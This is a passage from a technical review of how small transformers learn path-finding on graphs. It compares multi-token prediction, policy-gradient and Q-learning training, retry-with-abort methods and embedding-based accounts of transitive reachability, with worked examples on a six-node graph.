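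Huang and colleagues also analysed a two-layer model on a star with two paths of three nodes. The successful model works backwards from the end node. Its first layer looks up that node, which comes just before the start node at the end of the prompt. Its second layer finds the edge that leads to the end node, which gives the intermediate node. The extra prediction, of the token two steps ahead, helps because that token is the end node, which the extra output reads directly from the first layer. With next-token training alone, the first layer receives its gradient through an untrained second layer, and that gradient initially pushes attention away from the correct position.

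The proof covers only this very small graph and trains one layer at a time, not all layers jointly as in ordinary training. Still, the experiments show that the advantage of multi-token training extends to other tasks. On trees that branch at every step, where a model can't just follow the only edge, next-token models improved with more data, but multi-token models were still better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic task in which the model must find values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens.

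Huang and colleagues criticise the theory of Zhong and colleagues as largely qualitative, without a formal comparison of the two objectives. This seems fair, because Theorems 1 and 2 give the direction of each contribution to a gradient but don't establish what the final weights are or when the second-step loss outweighs the next-token loss. In the worked example, for instance, the two losses almost cancel for node 3.

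### Rewarding the model's own paths

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own paths instead of training on a fixed set. A program checks each path against the real graph, and training makes rewarded moves more likely.

Wang and colleagues apply this to a model that has already had ordinary next-token training, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Their main graph has 100 nodes and an edge probability of 0.15. They use about 20% of the reachable pairs for training, with ten random paths for each pair. The test pairs appear in neither stage of training. As in the other studies, the model has one layer, one head and an embedding dimension of 120.

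Next-token training has its lowest loss when the model copies the frequencies in the training text. This affects how the model learns edges as well as reachability. In a Blocksworld model, Wang and colleagues found low weights for some edges that occurred in training, mostly rare ones. On the random graph, longer supervised training steadily reduced accuracy on the test pairs.

They compare two reinforcement learning methods, policy gradient and Q-learning, which differ in how they use the reward.

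### Policy gradient and the value of exploration

Policy gradient multiplies the ordinary loss for a generated path by the path's reward. If valid paths get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the invalid paths add nothing to the loss, and what remains is exactly the next-token loss on the model's own valid paths (Theorem 4.1). The method therefore has no special ability to combine connections, and any advantage over supervised training must come from paths that weren't in the original text.

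In the six-node graph, suppose the model practises the pair (2, 5). At node 2, it has no good basis for choosing 3 over 6, but it samples its moves at random, so it sometimes goes to 3 and continues through 4 to 5. The program rewards that path, and the model trains on "2 5 2 3 4 5". Node 3 now has an observed entry for target 5, a connection that previously followed only from joining two paths.

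This works only for pairs that the model practises. In the main experiment, those pairs already had supervised training paths, so any new connection has to come from a different route between the same two nodes. The six-node graph has no such route for target 5, because the practice pairs would be (3, 5) and (4, 5), and each has only one route. In a large random graph whose edges run only from lower to higher numbers, two nodes whose numbers differ by 50 have about 140 routes between them on average, and the supervised text contains at most ten of these.

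Test accuracy rose under policy gradient, at least for a while. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model on pairs that it hadn't seen in supervised training. Accuracy on those pairs improved greatly when the model was allowed to move away from its starting point. Without any restraint, however, it gradually lost accuracy on supervised pairs that were no longer in its training.

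Continued training has another drawback. Theorem 4.2 shows that the scores of wrong next nodes keep falling, so errors on the practised pairs disappear. Theorem 4.3 shows that the choice among correct nodes then tends to become less even, because random differences reinforce themselves. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and both have probability 0.5. If the model picks the first, one gradient step of size 1 raises its probability to 0.73. The model is then more likely to pick it again, and the reward does not favour the second node to correct the imbalance.

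In the experiment, training accuracy reached 100%, and the number of different correct paths kept shrinking until the model produced only one for each pair. Test accuracy fell at the same time. The loss of variety is a problem for a method that depends on finding new paths, because the model has stopped exploring.

A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Theorem 4.4, training settles only where each next node k either has probability zero or satisfies

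q(k) ∝ q_base(k) · exp(p(k)/λ)

where q_base(k) is its starting probability and p(k) is the chance that a path through it succeeds. Say the starting model gives a good node probability 0.1 and a dead end 0.9, with success chances of 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the good node ends at only 0.23. With λ = 0.1, it ends above 0.999.

The penalty therefore preserves variety but can also preserve mistakes. For example, a connection missed in supervised training is likely to start with too low a probability. In the experiment with new practice pairs, a very small penalty (λ = 0.0001) gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

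### Q-learning and the source of the reward

Q-learning trains the score of each move to predict the total reward that the move can lead to. After a move from i to k, it compares the score of that move with

immediate reward + highest score available at k

and reduces the squared difference. The second term is the model's own current estimate, so information about the target can travel backwards along the graph, one edge at a time.

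Whether this works depends on the reward, and Wang and colleagues tried two kinds. An outcome reward gives 1 if the whole path is valid and reaches the target, and 0 otherwise. A process reward gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for every move along a non-existent edge, whatever happened earlier on the path.

With the process reward, the six-node graph works out as follows for target 5:

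- The move from 4 to 5 uses a real edge and reaches the target, so its score approaches 1.
- The move from 3 to 4 earns nothing itself, but a score of 1 is available at 4, so its score also approaches 1.
- The move from 2 to 3 approaches 1 for the same reason.
- The move from 2 to 6 uses a real edge, but every move out of 6 uses a false one. The best of these reach a total of 0, so the score for moving to 6 approaches 0.

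The model now prefers 3 to 6, and it has got there by combining "3 leads to 4" with "4 leads to 5". Theorem 5.2 proves the general result. If every combination of target, current node and next node keeps occurring during training, the score for moving from i to k with target t approaches

A^true(i, k) + R^true(t, k) − 1

A node scores 1 if it is a neighbour and can reach the target, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is.

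Theorem 5.3 covers the simplified model with separate weights for the current node and the target. The model is at a stable point, where the average update is zero, exactly when W^M holds the full adjacency table and W^V holds the full reachability table, apart from constants that cancel when the model adds them.

In the original six-node example, Q-learning can learn about node 3 even without practising a pair that needs it. Suppose the model is at node 4 with target 5 and tries an illegal move. Jumping to 3 brings a penalty of 1 but makes a score of 1 available, so the total is 0. Jumping to 6 brings the same penalty and leads nowhere, so the total is −1. In the simplified model, this difference raises W^V(5, 3) above W^V(5, 6), which the model can use when it is later at node 2. Policy gradient would discard both attempts as invalid paths.

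In the experiment, accuracy with the outcome reward fell to almost zero on both training and test pairs. The immediate reward is zero for any next node other than the target, so the score of a move to k must match the best score available at k. That best score is the same whether or not an edge leads to k, so the model can no longer distinguish real edges from false ones. Theorem 5.1 shows that at any stable point, all moves to nodes other than the target have the same score for that target.

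With process rewards, Q-learning matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did clearly better on the test pairs. It also kept more variety, since every correct next node approaches the same score instead of sharing a fixed total probability. It worked about equally well on paths generated by the original supervised model, so it doesn't need the model being trained to keep generating new paths.

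The limiting scores are so close together that sampling from them is unreliable. At node 2 with target 5, node 3 has a score of 1 and the other five nodes have 0, so softmax gives node 3 a probability of only 0.35. A model that always takes the highest score would choose correctly, and Wang and colleagues measured test accuracy this way. Sampling different correct paths reliably would require a lower temperature.

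### How far the table can grow

Two-token prediction reaches only a limited distance beyond the training paths because its training targets always come from the text. With an exact transfer matrix, each extra predicted token extends reachability by at most one edge. In the worked example, the model does not learn that node 2 leads to target 5, even after it has learned that node 3 does. The measured results are consistent with a partial fix, as the best models still fail on about 27% of degree-2 pairs and 55% of pairs of degree 3 and above.

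Policy gradient has no fixed distance limit, but the model can learn from a correct path only after finding it. If a path requires m choices, each between two equally likely options, the chance of finding it in one attempt is 1/2^m. Feng and colleagues also rely on repeated attempts, but their model makes them when answering, and its stored connections don't change.

Q-learning is the only one of the three methods with a proof suggesting that it learns the complete table. It can use each connection it infers to infer the next, so the distance to the target doesn't limit what it can learn. But the proof requires every combination of nodes, including every target, to keep occurring. Practice on a limited set of pairs doesn't guarantee that, and Q-learning learned more slowly when the practice pairs were new to the model.

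Both reinforcement learning methods also receive information that the example paths don't contain. A program with access to the true graph checks the model's attempts, and the process reward marks every false edge. Better results under this training show that the architecture can learn more, but not that it can do so from the original text alone. Multi-token prediction is a fairer test of that, since it uses the same text as the baseline.

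The reinforcement learning experiments also combine all test pairs in one accuracy figure, so the improvement could come from either better edge weights or new reachability. Testing a Q-learning model on pairs of degree 2 and 3 would show whether it comes as close to the full table in practice as the theorem allows.

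## Why accuracy on unseen connections is low but not zero

Zhong and colleagues found that after next-token training, a one-layer model still produces a valid path for about 64% of degree-2 pairs and 31% of harder ones. These results fit two explanations. If the model stores only the connections it observed, accuracy should fall at degree 2, and it does. But the model still gets most degree-2 pairs right without having observed the needed connection, and joining known segments would explain that. Deciding between the two requires measuring how often a model would find a valid path by following real edges without any information about where they lead.

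### A correct path without the connection

The pair (2, 5) in the six-node graph has degree 2, and the move out of node 2 decides the outcome. Four nodes have something in their favour:

| next node | training moves to it from node 2 | training moves to it with target 5 | what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3→4→5, a valid path |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | a dead end |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | a false edge, then 4→5 |
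| 5 | 0 | 2 | a false edge straight to the target |

The current node supports 3 and 6, the target supports 4 and 5, and no node has support from both. A model that has learned the edges firmly enough won't choose 4 or 5, which leaves 3 and 6. The target weights don't favor either one, so the choice depends on how often each edge occurred in training. The edge to 3 occurred twice as often as the edge to 6, so a model that samples in proportion to these counts moves to 3 two-thirds of the time, and a model that always takes the more frequent edge moves there every time.

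From node 3, the stored tables are enough to complete the path. At node 3, both the current node and the target support node 4, and at node 4 both support node 5. The finished path "2 3 4 5" contains two known segments and looks exactly like the output of a model that joined them, but the model chose node 3 without using the fact that 3 leads to 5.

Adding two more copies of "2 6 2 6" to the training text would lower accuracy on this pair from 67% to 40% for the sampling model and from 100% to 0% for the other model, even though the extra copies contain no information about whether 2 can reach 5.

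### The missing control

One way to measure this effect is to run an adjacency-only walker on the same test pairs. The walker knows every edge, ignores the target when it chooses a move, and stops if it happens to arrive there. Its accuracy at each degree would show what a model can achieve without any knowledge of reachability. For the five held-out pairs of the six-node graph, the results are:

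| how the walker chooses among neighbours | degree 2 | degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| all equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| in proportion to training frequency | 56% | 67% |
| always the most frequent | 67% | 100% |

Two of the walkers do better at degree 3 than at degree 2 because both degree-3 pairs use the frequent edge 2→3, while one of the degree-2 pairs, (1, 6), needs the rarer one. A baseline like this doesn't have to fall as the degree rises, so the definition of degree isn't enough to predict it.

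A random walk is less likely to reach its target by luck in a large random graph than in a graph with a single fork. In the large graph, every later node is equally likely to be a neighbour of the current one, so a uniform choice among neighbours is, averaged over graphs, a uniform choice among all later nodes. When the walk first reaches or passes node t, it is therefore as likely to land on any given node after t as on t itself. In a graph of n nodes, its chance of hitting t is at most 1/(n − t + 1), which is 1.4% for target 30 in a 100-node graph. The chance would be somewhat higher for connected pairs alone, but still small.

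A better comparison for the first position is a walker that uses the observed tables wherever they support a move and otherwise chooses by edges alone. At degree 2, it makes at least one move by edges alone before it can use the tables.

The size of the graph matters for this walker too. Pairs of degree 2 and above probably tend to have low-numbered targets, since few nodes lead to such targets and few training paths end at them. In a 100-node graph with an edge probability of 0.1, a walker going from node 10 to node 30 has on average 1.9 neighbours numbered below 30 and 7 numbered above 30, from which it can't reach the target. If it chose uniformly, the target would still be reachable after the first move at most about a fifth of the time.

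The trained models do much better than that. If they complete the rest of a degree-2 path as reliably as they solve degree-1 pairs, their 64% accuracy implies that they make the correct first move about 74% of the time.

Edge frequency could explain part of the difference. Low-numbered neighbours can reach more targets, so they appear on more training paths, and favouring them helps when the target has a low number. A model might also learn the rough order of the nodes and avoid those beyond the target, which would leave about two candidates in the example. In either case, the model would not have learned that a particular node leads to a particular target.

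The target weights may also contain more than the observed connections. Feng and colleagues reconstructed these weights for three one-layer architectures, which differed in embedding size or number of heads, on graphs of five sizes. In 13 of the 15 combinations, true but unobserved connections had an average weight closer to that of observed connections than to that of non-existent ones. This qualifies the result of Wang and colleagues, who had found almost no difference between unobserved and non-existent connections. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree.

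The comparison covered only nodes numbered below the target, so a model can't produce the gap just by avoiding higher-numbered nodes. But a node with many outgoing edges can reach more targets and also appears on more training paths. A model that gave such nodes a higher weight for every target would show the same average gap, even if it stored no specific unobserved connections.

Wang and colleagues, Khona and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues report results for neither kind of walker, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy on unseen pairs comes from luck and edge frequency. This control would take little compute because it requires no further training, only the graph, the training paths and the test pairs.

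### What a limit on path length does to the degree

The strictest test for the second position is the layered-graph experiment by Khona and colleagues, which trains on pairs fewer than Δ layers apart and tests on pairs at least Δ layers apart. Its test pairs all have degree 2 or higher. Their exact degree follows from the distance alone if coverage is full, meaning that the training text includes every path between every allowed pair:

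1. Only nodes at most Δ − 2 layers before target t can have an observed entry for t.
2. With full coverage, every node within that range that leads to t and has an incoming edge does get an entry, because some training path starts one layer earlier and runs through it.
3. A source Δ layers before t has neighbours Δ − 1 layers before t, which have no entry. On any route to t, the node after that lies Δ − 2 layers before t and has one. The pair is therefore of degree 2.
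4. A source Δ + 1 layers before t is one step further from the nearest observed entry, so the pair has degree 3. All longer distances fall into the category "3 or more".

With Δ = 3 and ten layers, pairs three layers apart have degree 2, and pairs four to nine layers apart have degree 3 or more, which is the harder category. The test covers 28 combinations of source and target layer, and 21 of them are in the harder category.

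The experiment's training text contained every edge but only 20% of the allowed connected pairs. Leaving out pairs can only remove observed entries, so the degree of a test pair either stays the same or rises.

For example, suppose a→b→c→d is the only route from a to d, and Δ = 3. Node c gets an observed entry for d if the training text has a path to d that starts one layer before c and goes through c. If c has two incoming edges, two pairs could supply such a path, and the chance that training includes neither is 0.8², or 64%. If it includes neither, (a, d) has degree 3 instead of 2.

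This experiment tests transitive reachability, and the test is harder by degree than the one in ALPINE, where the 100-node graph had no test pairs of degree 3 or more.

The layered graph may also make it easier to guess correctly, because it is sparse. Even at an edge probability of 0.1, each node has only two edges on average into the next layer of 20 nodes. If a node has exactly two neighbours and at least one leads to the goal, a random choice between them is right at least half the time. By contrast, node 10 in the random-graph example has about nine neighbours.

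The number of blind moves grows with the distance to the goal. With full coverage, a goal D layers away requires D − Δ + 1 blind moves before the observed tables apply. For Δ = 3, that is one move at distance 3 and seven at distance 9. If each blind move were a choice between two equally likely options, only one of them right, the chance of getting all seven right would be below 1%. The real chance is higher because distant goals usually have several routes, but measuring how much higher would require running the walker on the graph.

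### Two studies with different scores

The experiments in the two 2024 studies differ in several other ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Khona and colleagues, random graph | Khona and colleagues, path-length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nodes | 100 to 500 | 200 | 200, in ten layers |
| embedding dimensions | 120 | 64 | 64 |
| counts as correct | a valid path | the right label | the right label |
| degree of test pairs | mixed | probably mostly 0 and 1 | 2 or more |

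The most important difference is probably the scoring. Suppose a model answers the query (2, 5) by jumping from 2 to 4 along a false edge and then moving to 5. Wang and colleagues would count this as an error. In the label test, the model would probably end with "path", as training sequences that reach their goal do, and its answer would count as correct.

Label accuracy and path accuracy also have different chance baselines. On a test with equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, guessing gives 50% accuracy on labels but almost no valid paths. A model that correctly labels every unconnected pair and 60% of the connected ones scores 80% on labels. That 80% is not comparable to the 64% of degree-2 pairs for which a next-token model writes a valid path.

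The training format raises a further doubt about the label. An unconnected pair has no path, so its sequence presumably contains only the goal, the start and "no path". If so, a stepwise model must choose between "no path" and a first step right after reading the start node, so it would largely decide the label before joining any segments.

The path-length limit creates a bias in the direct model's training data. The training set includes connected pairs only at distances below Δ, but Khona and colleagues draw its unconnected pairs from the whole graph. All training pairs with a goal Δ or more layers ahead are therefore labeled "no path". A direct model could fit these examples perfectly by rejecting every pair at such distances, but it would then get every connected test pair wrong.

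A smaller Δ extends this rule to more distances. The gap between stepwise and direct accuracy could therefore widen as Δ falls, even if the stepwise model got no better at joining segments. The stepwise model's first decision may have the same bias, so its advantage still needs an explanation, and stitching is a reasonable candidate.

Embedding size seems less likely to explain why the studies disagree. On 200-node graphs, Wang and colleagues used nearly twice as many embedding dimensions as Khona and colleagues. Khona and colleagues' one-layer model needed only about 20 dimensions to solve every held-out pair on its random graph, although most of those pairs probably required little joining.

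The way a model picks its moves could matter more. That one-layer model always takes the highest-scoring node, whereas Wang and colleagues' models sample the next node. If a model gives the right node a probability of 95% at each of five moves, the same weights produce a valid path 77% of the time with sampling and every time when the top node is always taken.

The high label accuracy in one study and the low path accuracy at degree 2 in the other could both be true of the same kind of model. Researchers could compare the two positions directly by training one model on the layered graph and reporting valid paths, labels and the walker's accuracy at each distance.

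### Flagging a false edge and starting again

A model that sometimes finds the right path by chance can improve its results by retrying, if something detects the failed attempts. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues showed how to train the model itself to detect some of them.

They add error sequences to the training text. Each consists of the valid beginning of a path, one move along a false edge, and an abort token. In the six-node graph, "1 3 1 2 5" followed by the abort token is an error sequence because no edge leads from 2 to 5. Only the abort token counts towards the loss, so the model learns to flag a false move without learning to make one. To build these sequences, the researchers only have to check whether one edge exists, not whether the path could still reach its target.

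Detecting a false edge requires a different computation from choosing the next node, because it depends on the combination of the previous and current nodes. Adding a separate score for each node isn't enough. In the six-node graph, 1→2 and 3→4 are edges, while 1→4 and 3→2 are not. With additive scores, the two edges' scores add up to the same total as the two false edges' scores, because both totals contain the same four terms, so no threshold can separate the edges from the false edges.

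Feng and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can make this check. One head retrieves the previous node's row of the adjacency table, and the feed-forward layer looks up the current node in that row. The other head retrieves the target's row of the reachability table, so the same model can also choose next nodes.

Their interventions suggest that trained models work in a similar way. On 300-node graphs, models with 384 embedding dimensions gave the abort token a probability of 0.99 after a false move. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

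- Removing both heads' attention to the previous node lowered the probability to 0.008.
- Replacing the previous node with one that made the path valid lowered it to 0.001.
- Removing the output of the feed-forward layer lowered it to zero.

In all these cases the current node could still reach the target, so the model wasn't aborting because of a dead end. When the last move was valid but led to a node that couldn't reach the target, the models aborted with an average probability of 0.72. The training labels didn't mark dead ends, but about 37% of the error sequences happened to end at one, which gave the models an indirect signal. Many of these dead ends probably had higher numbers than the target, which would make them easy to recognise.

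At test time, an external program discards any attempt that contains the abort token or doesn't end at the target. It then restarts the model from the original prompt, up to 100 attempts in total. For the query (2, 5), a model that moves to 6 has no real edge to follow. It can stop there, and the program will reject the path, or it can take a false edge, which should trigger the abort token. On the next attempt, it may choose 3.

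With 384 dimensions, this procedure returned valid paths for 98.9 to 99.7% of test pairs, depending on the size of the graph. Models without abort training, which retried only when an attempt didn't end at the target, reached 95.0 to 98.3%. The models with abort training needed only slightly more attempts, averaging 1.03 to 1.09 per pair, compared with 1.01 for the others.

Half the sequences in the new training mix are error sequences, so a model trains on fewer correct paths in the same number of updates. This lowered the share of valid first attempts by at most 2.8 percentage points with 384 dimensions, but by about 11 with 120 dimensions and 500 nodes. On one 300-node graph, when both models were given twice as many updates, the abort model was ahead, at 99.6% against 96.9%.

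The study doesn't report accuracy by degree. If only 1% of the test pairs had degree 2 or more, a method could fail on all of them and still reach 99% accuracy. Success after a retry also doesn't show that the model has inferred a missing connection, because it may have made the same uncertain choice again with a better result.

### How much repeated attempts can recover

Feng and colleagues remark that retrying can overcome incomplete observed reachability. If each attempt at a pair succeeds independently with a fixed probability π, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

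1 − (1 − π)^K

The argument assumes that a check catches every false edge and every wrong endpoint. It also requires random sampling, because a model that always takes the highest-scoring node would repeat the same failed path.

For the query (2, 5) with π = 2/3, three attempts give a success rate of 96%. With π = 0.3, ten attempts give 97%. With π = 0.001, even a hundred attempts give less than 10%. Under the formula, repeated attempts eventually succeed for any π above zero, but this can take far too many attempts to be practical.

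It is tempting to insert the average accuracy for a whole group of pairs, such as the 31% at degree 3 and above. This overstates the gain, because π belongs to a single pair and can vary a great deal within the group. The next table shows three groups with the same average:

| success chance of each pair | average π | solved within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for all pairs | 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.6 for half, 0 for half | 0.3 | 50% |
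| 1 for 30%, 0 for 70% | 0.3 | 30% |

Extra attempts add little for a pair that the model already solves most of the time, so the easy pairs can't make up for the hard ones. Because the formula is concave in π, the average success rate for any K above 1 is lower than the formula gives for the average π, unless all pairs have the same π.

The value of π probably varies widely between pairs because some edges were more common in training than others. It is high for pairs whose correct first edge was common and low for pairs that need a rare edge at the same node. To predict the effect of retrying, researchers would have to estimate π for each pair by sampling it many times, apply the formula to each pair, and then average the results.

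Errors in the check impose another limit. Suppose that an attempt gives a valid path with probability a and an invalid path that the program accepts with probability b. The program rejects all other attempts. With unlimited retries, the final answer is valid with probability

a / (a + b)

If a is 0.30 and b is 0.05, this is 86%. For a harder pair, where a is 0.05 and b is the same, it is 50%, no matter how many attempts the program allows.

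In the same study, such errors were clearly the main problem on Countdown, a task where the model combines three numbers by arithmetic to reach a given result. Abort training raised the share of problems solved with retries by about 8 percentage points, but the procedure still failed on 51% of problems. It used up its 100 attempts on only 1.2% of problems. In nearly all the other failures, it accepted a solution with wrong arithmetic or a number that wasn't available, so more attempts would have made little difference.

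## Whether the training loss rules out transitive reachability

Theorem 3 shows that next-token training never increases the weight for an unobserved connection. Wang and colleagues also claim in their discussion that storing such connections would raise the training loss. If that is true, a model with the full reachability table would fit its training text worse than one with only the observed table, and better optimisation would move the model further from the full table. If the claim is false, training could reach the full table, and something else must explain why it doesn't.

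Wang and colleagues argue that the loss is lowest when the model copies the training frequencies N(i, j, k) / N(i, j) for current node i, target j and next node k. This frequency is zero if k never follows i on a training path to j, so they conclude that a model can learn an unobserved connection only by departing from these frequencies.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a high weight doesn't guarantee a high probability. The model adds W^M(i, k) to W^V(j, k) before it makes a prediction, so W^M(i, k) can cancel a high W^V(j, k). Whether it can do so without raising the training loss depends on which nodes have an edge to k. The two cases below use the simplified model, where the score is exactly this sum.

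### A connection that costs loss

We can illustrate the first case by adding an edge 2→4 to the six-node graph and the sequence "2 4 2 4" to the training text. Node 3 can reach 4, but no training path to 4 includes a move to 3, so this connection is unobserved. The text does contain a step with current node 2 and target 4, where the next node is 4. Node 3 is also a neighbour of 2, and it follows 2 in training paths to other targets.

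Suppose the model stores the true tables with every entry either high or low, as in Theorem 2. At node 2 with target 4, nodes 3 and 4 both have two high entries, so each gets a probability of about one half. The training text always moves to 4, so the loss on this move is about log 2, or 0.69. With the observed table, only node 4 has two high entries, and the loss is close to zero. The claim holds here, even though "2 3 4" is as valid a path as "2 4".

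More generally, if the model gives probability ε to a node that never follows i on a path to j, the loss is at least −log(1 − ε) above its minimum for each of the N(i, j) moves. This excess is very small when ε is small, and a model with more than two levels can make ε small. Let W^V(4, 3) be 10 lower than W^V(4, 4), and let W^V(4, 6), the entry for the dead end, be another 10 lower. At node 2, the probability of node 3 and the loss are then both about 0.00005. The table still separates node 3, which leads to 4, from node 6, which doesn't.

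### A connection that costs nothing

The second case is the one from the original six-node graph, with node 3 and target 5:

1. The text combines target 5 with only two current nodes, 3 and 4. The weight W^V(5, 3) therefore affects the loss only at those two nodes.
2. Neither of them has an edge to node 3. The weights W^M(3, 3) and W^M(4, 3) belong to moves that never occur in the text, whatever the target, so lowering them can't raise the loss.
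3. Now raise W^V(5, 3) by 10 and lower W^M(3, 3) and W^M(4, 3) by 10. With target 5, the score of node 3 stays the same at both current nodes, and so does the loss on those moves.
4. W^M(3, 3) also affects the move from 3 to 4 in "3 4 3 4". There the probability of node 3 falls, which lowers the loss slightly.
5. At node 2 the model uses W^M(2, 3), which hasn't changed. With target 5, the score of node 3 is therefore 10 higher than before. If nodes 3 and 6 were level, the odds are now about 22,000 to 1 in favour of node 3.

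The model now has the missing connection, and its training loss is slightly lower. The same steps work for any unobserved connection from k to j, as long as k is not a neighbour of any current node that appears with target j in the text.

The same kind of weight changes can also encode connections that don't exist. Raising W^V(5, 6) and lowering W^M(3, 6) and W^M(4, 6) would send the model from node 2 into the dead end, again without increasing the loss. So the loss neither penalises the true connection nor favours it over the false one.

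### Storing the whole table

The two cases combine into a general result for the simplified model, provided that the text contains every edge. Start from any weights at all, and keep the entries for edges and observed connections as they are. Then choose a large number B and set the other entries as follows:

- current-node weights for edges that don't exist: −3B
- target weights for true but unobserved connections: −B
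- target weights for connections that don't exist: −2B

Every move in the text leads to a node with both a real edge and an observed connection, so that node's score doesn't change. A competing node's score also stays the same unless the node has at least one of the new entries, in which case its score falls without limit as B grows. So in the limit, the loss is no higher than with the original weights.

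With the new weights, the model also finds a path for every reachable pair. A neighbour scores about −B or higher if it can reach the target and about −2B if it can't, while a node that isn't a neighbour scores about −3B or less. For large B, a correct move always scores highest.

So the loss doesn't rule out transitive reachability in this model. The claim of Wang and colleagues holds only under further conditions, such as all stored connections having the same weight. It is also somewhat plausible when weight growth is limited, for example by weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

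In the same discussion, Wang and colleagues write that the training data and the loss don't provide enough information to teach transitivity. This weaker claim fits the derivation much better. Zhong and colleagues are also more cautious, writing that the next-token loss encourages the target weights to capture observed reachability.

The average weights that Feng and colleagues reconstructed resemble the three levels above, but averages can't show that a model stored the right individual connections.

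### Why gradient descent misses these solutions

Theorem 3 and the derivation are compatible because a gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Raising W^V(5, 3) alone increases the loss. The loss stays the same only if two other weights fall by the same amount. Gradient descent instead lowers all three weights together, because each contributes to predicting a step that never appears in the training text.

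Longer training wouldn't correct this in the six-node example. When a linear model can fit its data perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss tends towards the max-margin solution, which separates right answers from wrong ones as widely as possible for weights of a given overall size. This solution is unique, and nodes 3 and 6 are interchangeable in the rows that matter for target 5, so it must give both nodes the same weight for that target. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses the max-margin solution to describe what a simplified transformer learns about ordered items.

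The failure in the example therefore comes from the trajectory gradient descent follows through weight space. That trajectory may differ in a full transformer, whose learned embeddings share information between entries.

That sharing also determines what the model predicts for combinations missing from the training text. The six-node graph has 12 combinations of a current node and a different target reachable from it. The training text contains seven of them, and the other five are the held-out pairs. The loss has no term for the prediction at node 2 with target 5, so any preference the model has there comes from weights it learned from other predictions. The question is which kinds of sharing produce the right preference.

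### Ranking items from neighbouring pairs

Ordered lists are a simple case in which sharing lets a model handle pairs it wasn't trained on. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, gave seven images a fixed order from A to G and trained a two-layer transformer to say which of two images ranks higher. Training included only neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C. The trained model scored above chance on pairs at every distance, and it did better on pairs that were further apart.

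The researchers point out that a model that memorised only the neighbouring pairs would have fitted the training data equally well. The usual explanation for the result is that the model gives each item a single number, its rank, and compares the two ranks. If training makes rank(A) − rank(B) and rank(B) − rank(C) both at least 1, then rank(A) − rank(C) is at least 2. The smallest numbers that satisfy all six neighbouring comparisons are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Items further apart in the order differ more in rank, which also explains why distant pairs are easier.

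If a model assigns each item a single number, fitting the neighbouring pairs guarantees the right answer for the other pairs. The simplified path-finding model has no such constraint, because W^V(5, 3) is a separate weight.

Geerts and colleagues also gave the model a new ranking in each prompt, so that it couldn't store the order in its weights. When they again trained only on neighbouring pairs, the model learned to find the queried pair in the prompt and copy its label, and it made no transitive inferences. It did make them when it was trained on distant pairs, or when it was first trained on linear regression (fitting a linear rule to examples in the prompt). Copying and transitive inference both fit the neighbouring pairs, and what the model had learned before determined which one it used.

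A single rank isn't enough for path-finding, though, because nodes 3 and 6 both come directly after node 2. Two numbers per node are enough for this graph. Under the rule that Roy and Saparov use for grids, these coordinates give the correct answer for every pair:

| node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| second coordinate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

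Node 3 can reach node 5 because 5 is at least 3 and 6 is at least 4. Node 6 can't reach node 5 because its first coordinate is larger than node 5's.

Roy and Saparov varied the number of coordinates that a graph needs. On 100-node grids, accuracy was much lower with five dimensions than with one. Increasing the embedding from 256 to 1,024 dimensions hardly helped, but increasing the number of nodes to 400 brought accuracy on the higher-dimensional grids closer to 100%. Similarly, on 100-node graphs made of separate chains, accuracy was close to 100% with one or five chains and fell as the number rose to 10, 15 and 20.

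The training labels covered nearly every pair, so only a few had to be inferred from the learned coordinates. A path-finding model has to infer far more missing pairs from much less information.

### A graph stored as a map

The strongest evidence against a pure lookup table comes from Noroozizadeh and colleagues, whose models learned star-shaped graphs from their edges and from example paths. One graph had 5,000 arms, with five nodes on each path from the centre to the end of an arm. Two others had 10,000 arms each, one with six nodes per path and the other with ten. The transformers had 12 layers and 384 embedding dimensions, or 784 for the graph with ten-node paths.

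With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first step from the centre is right 0.01% of the time. On all three graphs, accuracy on unseen arms was far higher. Stitching can't explain this, because the arms share only the centre node, so the test paths contain no segment of a training path.

Two further experiments show that the information came from the learned embeddings. In one, the researchers trained a model only on edges and then taught it the first step for some of the arms. It then did well on the remaining arms, so training on edges alone had already organised its embeddings in a useful way. In the other, they froze the embeddings and trained only the other weights, and the models failed. The simplified path-finding model also has fixed embeddings, so Theorem 3 applies to a setting without the trainable embeddings that these models needed.

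A network can also store the same edges in different ways. On a cycle of 15 nodes, a small network with low initial embedding values and a learning rate of 0.0001 arranged the nodes in a pattern that reflected the cycle. With much larger initial values and everything else unchanged, it stored the edges as a lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made the embeddings reflect the cycle more closely again. These results support the derivation's conclusion that the training loss alone doesn't determine which solution a model reaches.

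Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the map to the graph's leading eigenvectors, patterns over the nodes that capture its large-scale shape. In their simplest model, the embeddings align with these patterns. The same patterns dominate high powers of the adjacency matrix, whose entries count long routes, so nodes several steps apart can have related embeddings.

This explanation depends on edges that run both ways. In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), every eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is zero, and powers of the matrix higher than the length of the longest path are zero too. A map of a DAG would have to arise in some other way, or the model would have to learn the reverse of each edge as well.

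### The missing reverse edges

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that ALPINE's models failed because they trained only on paths, whereas their own models also memorised edges. But ALPINE's training text includes every edge as its own path. The direction of the edges seems a more likely cause.

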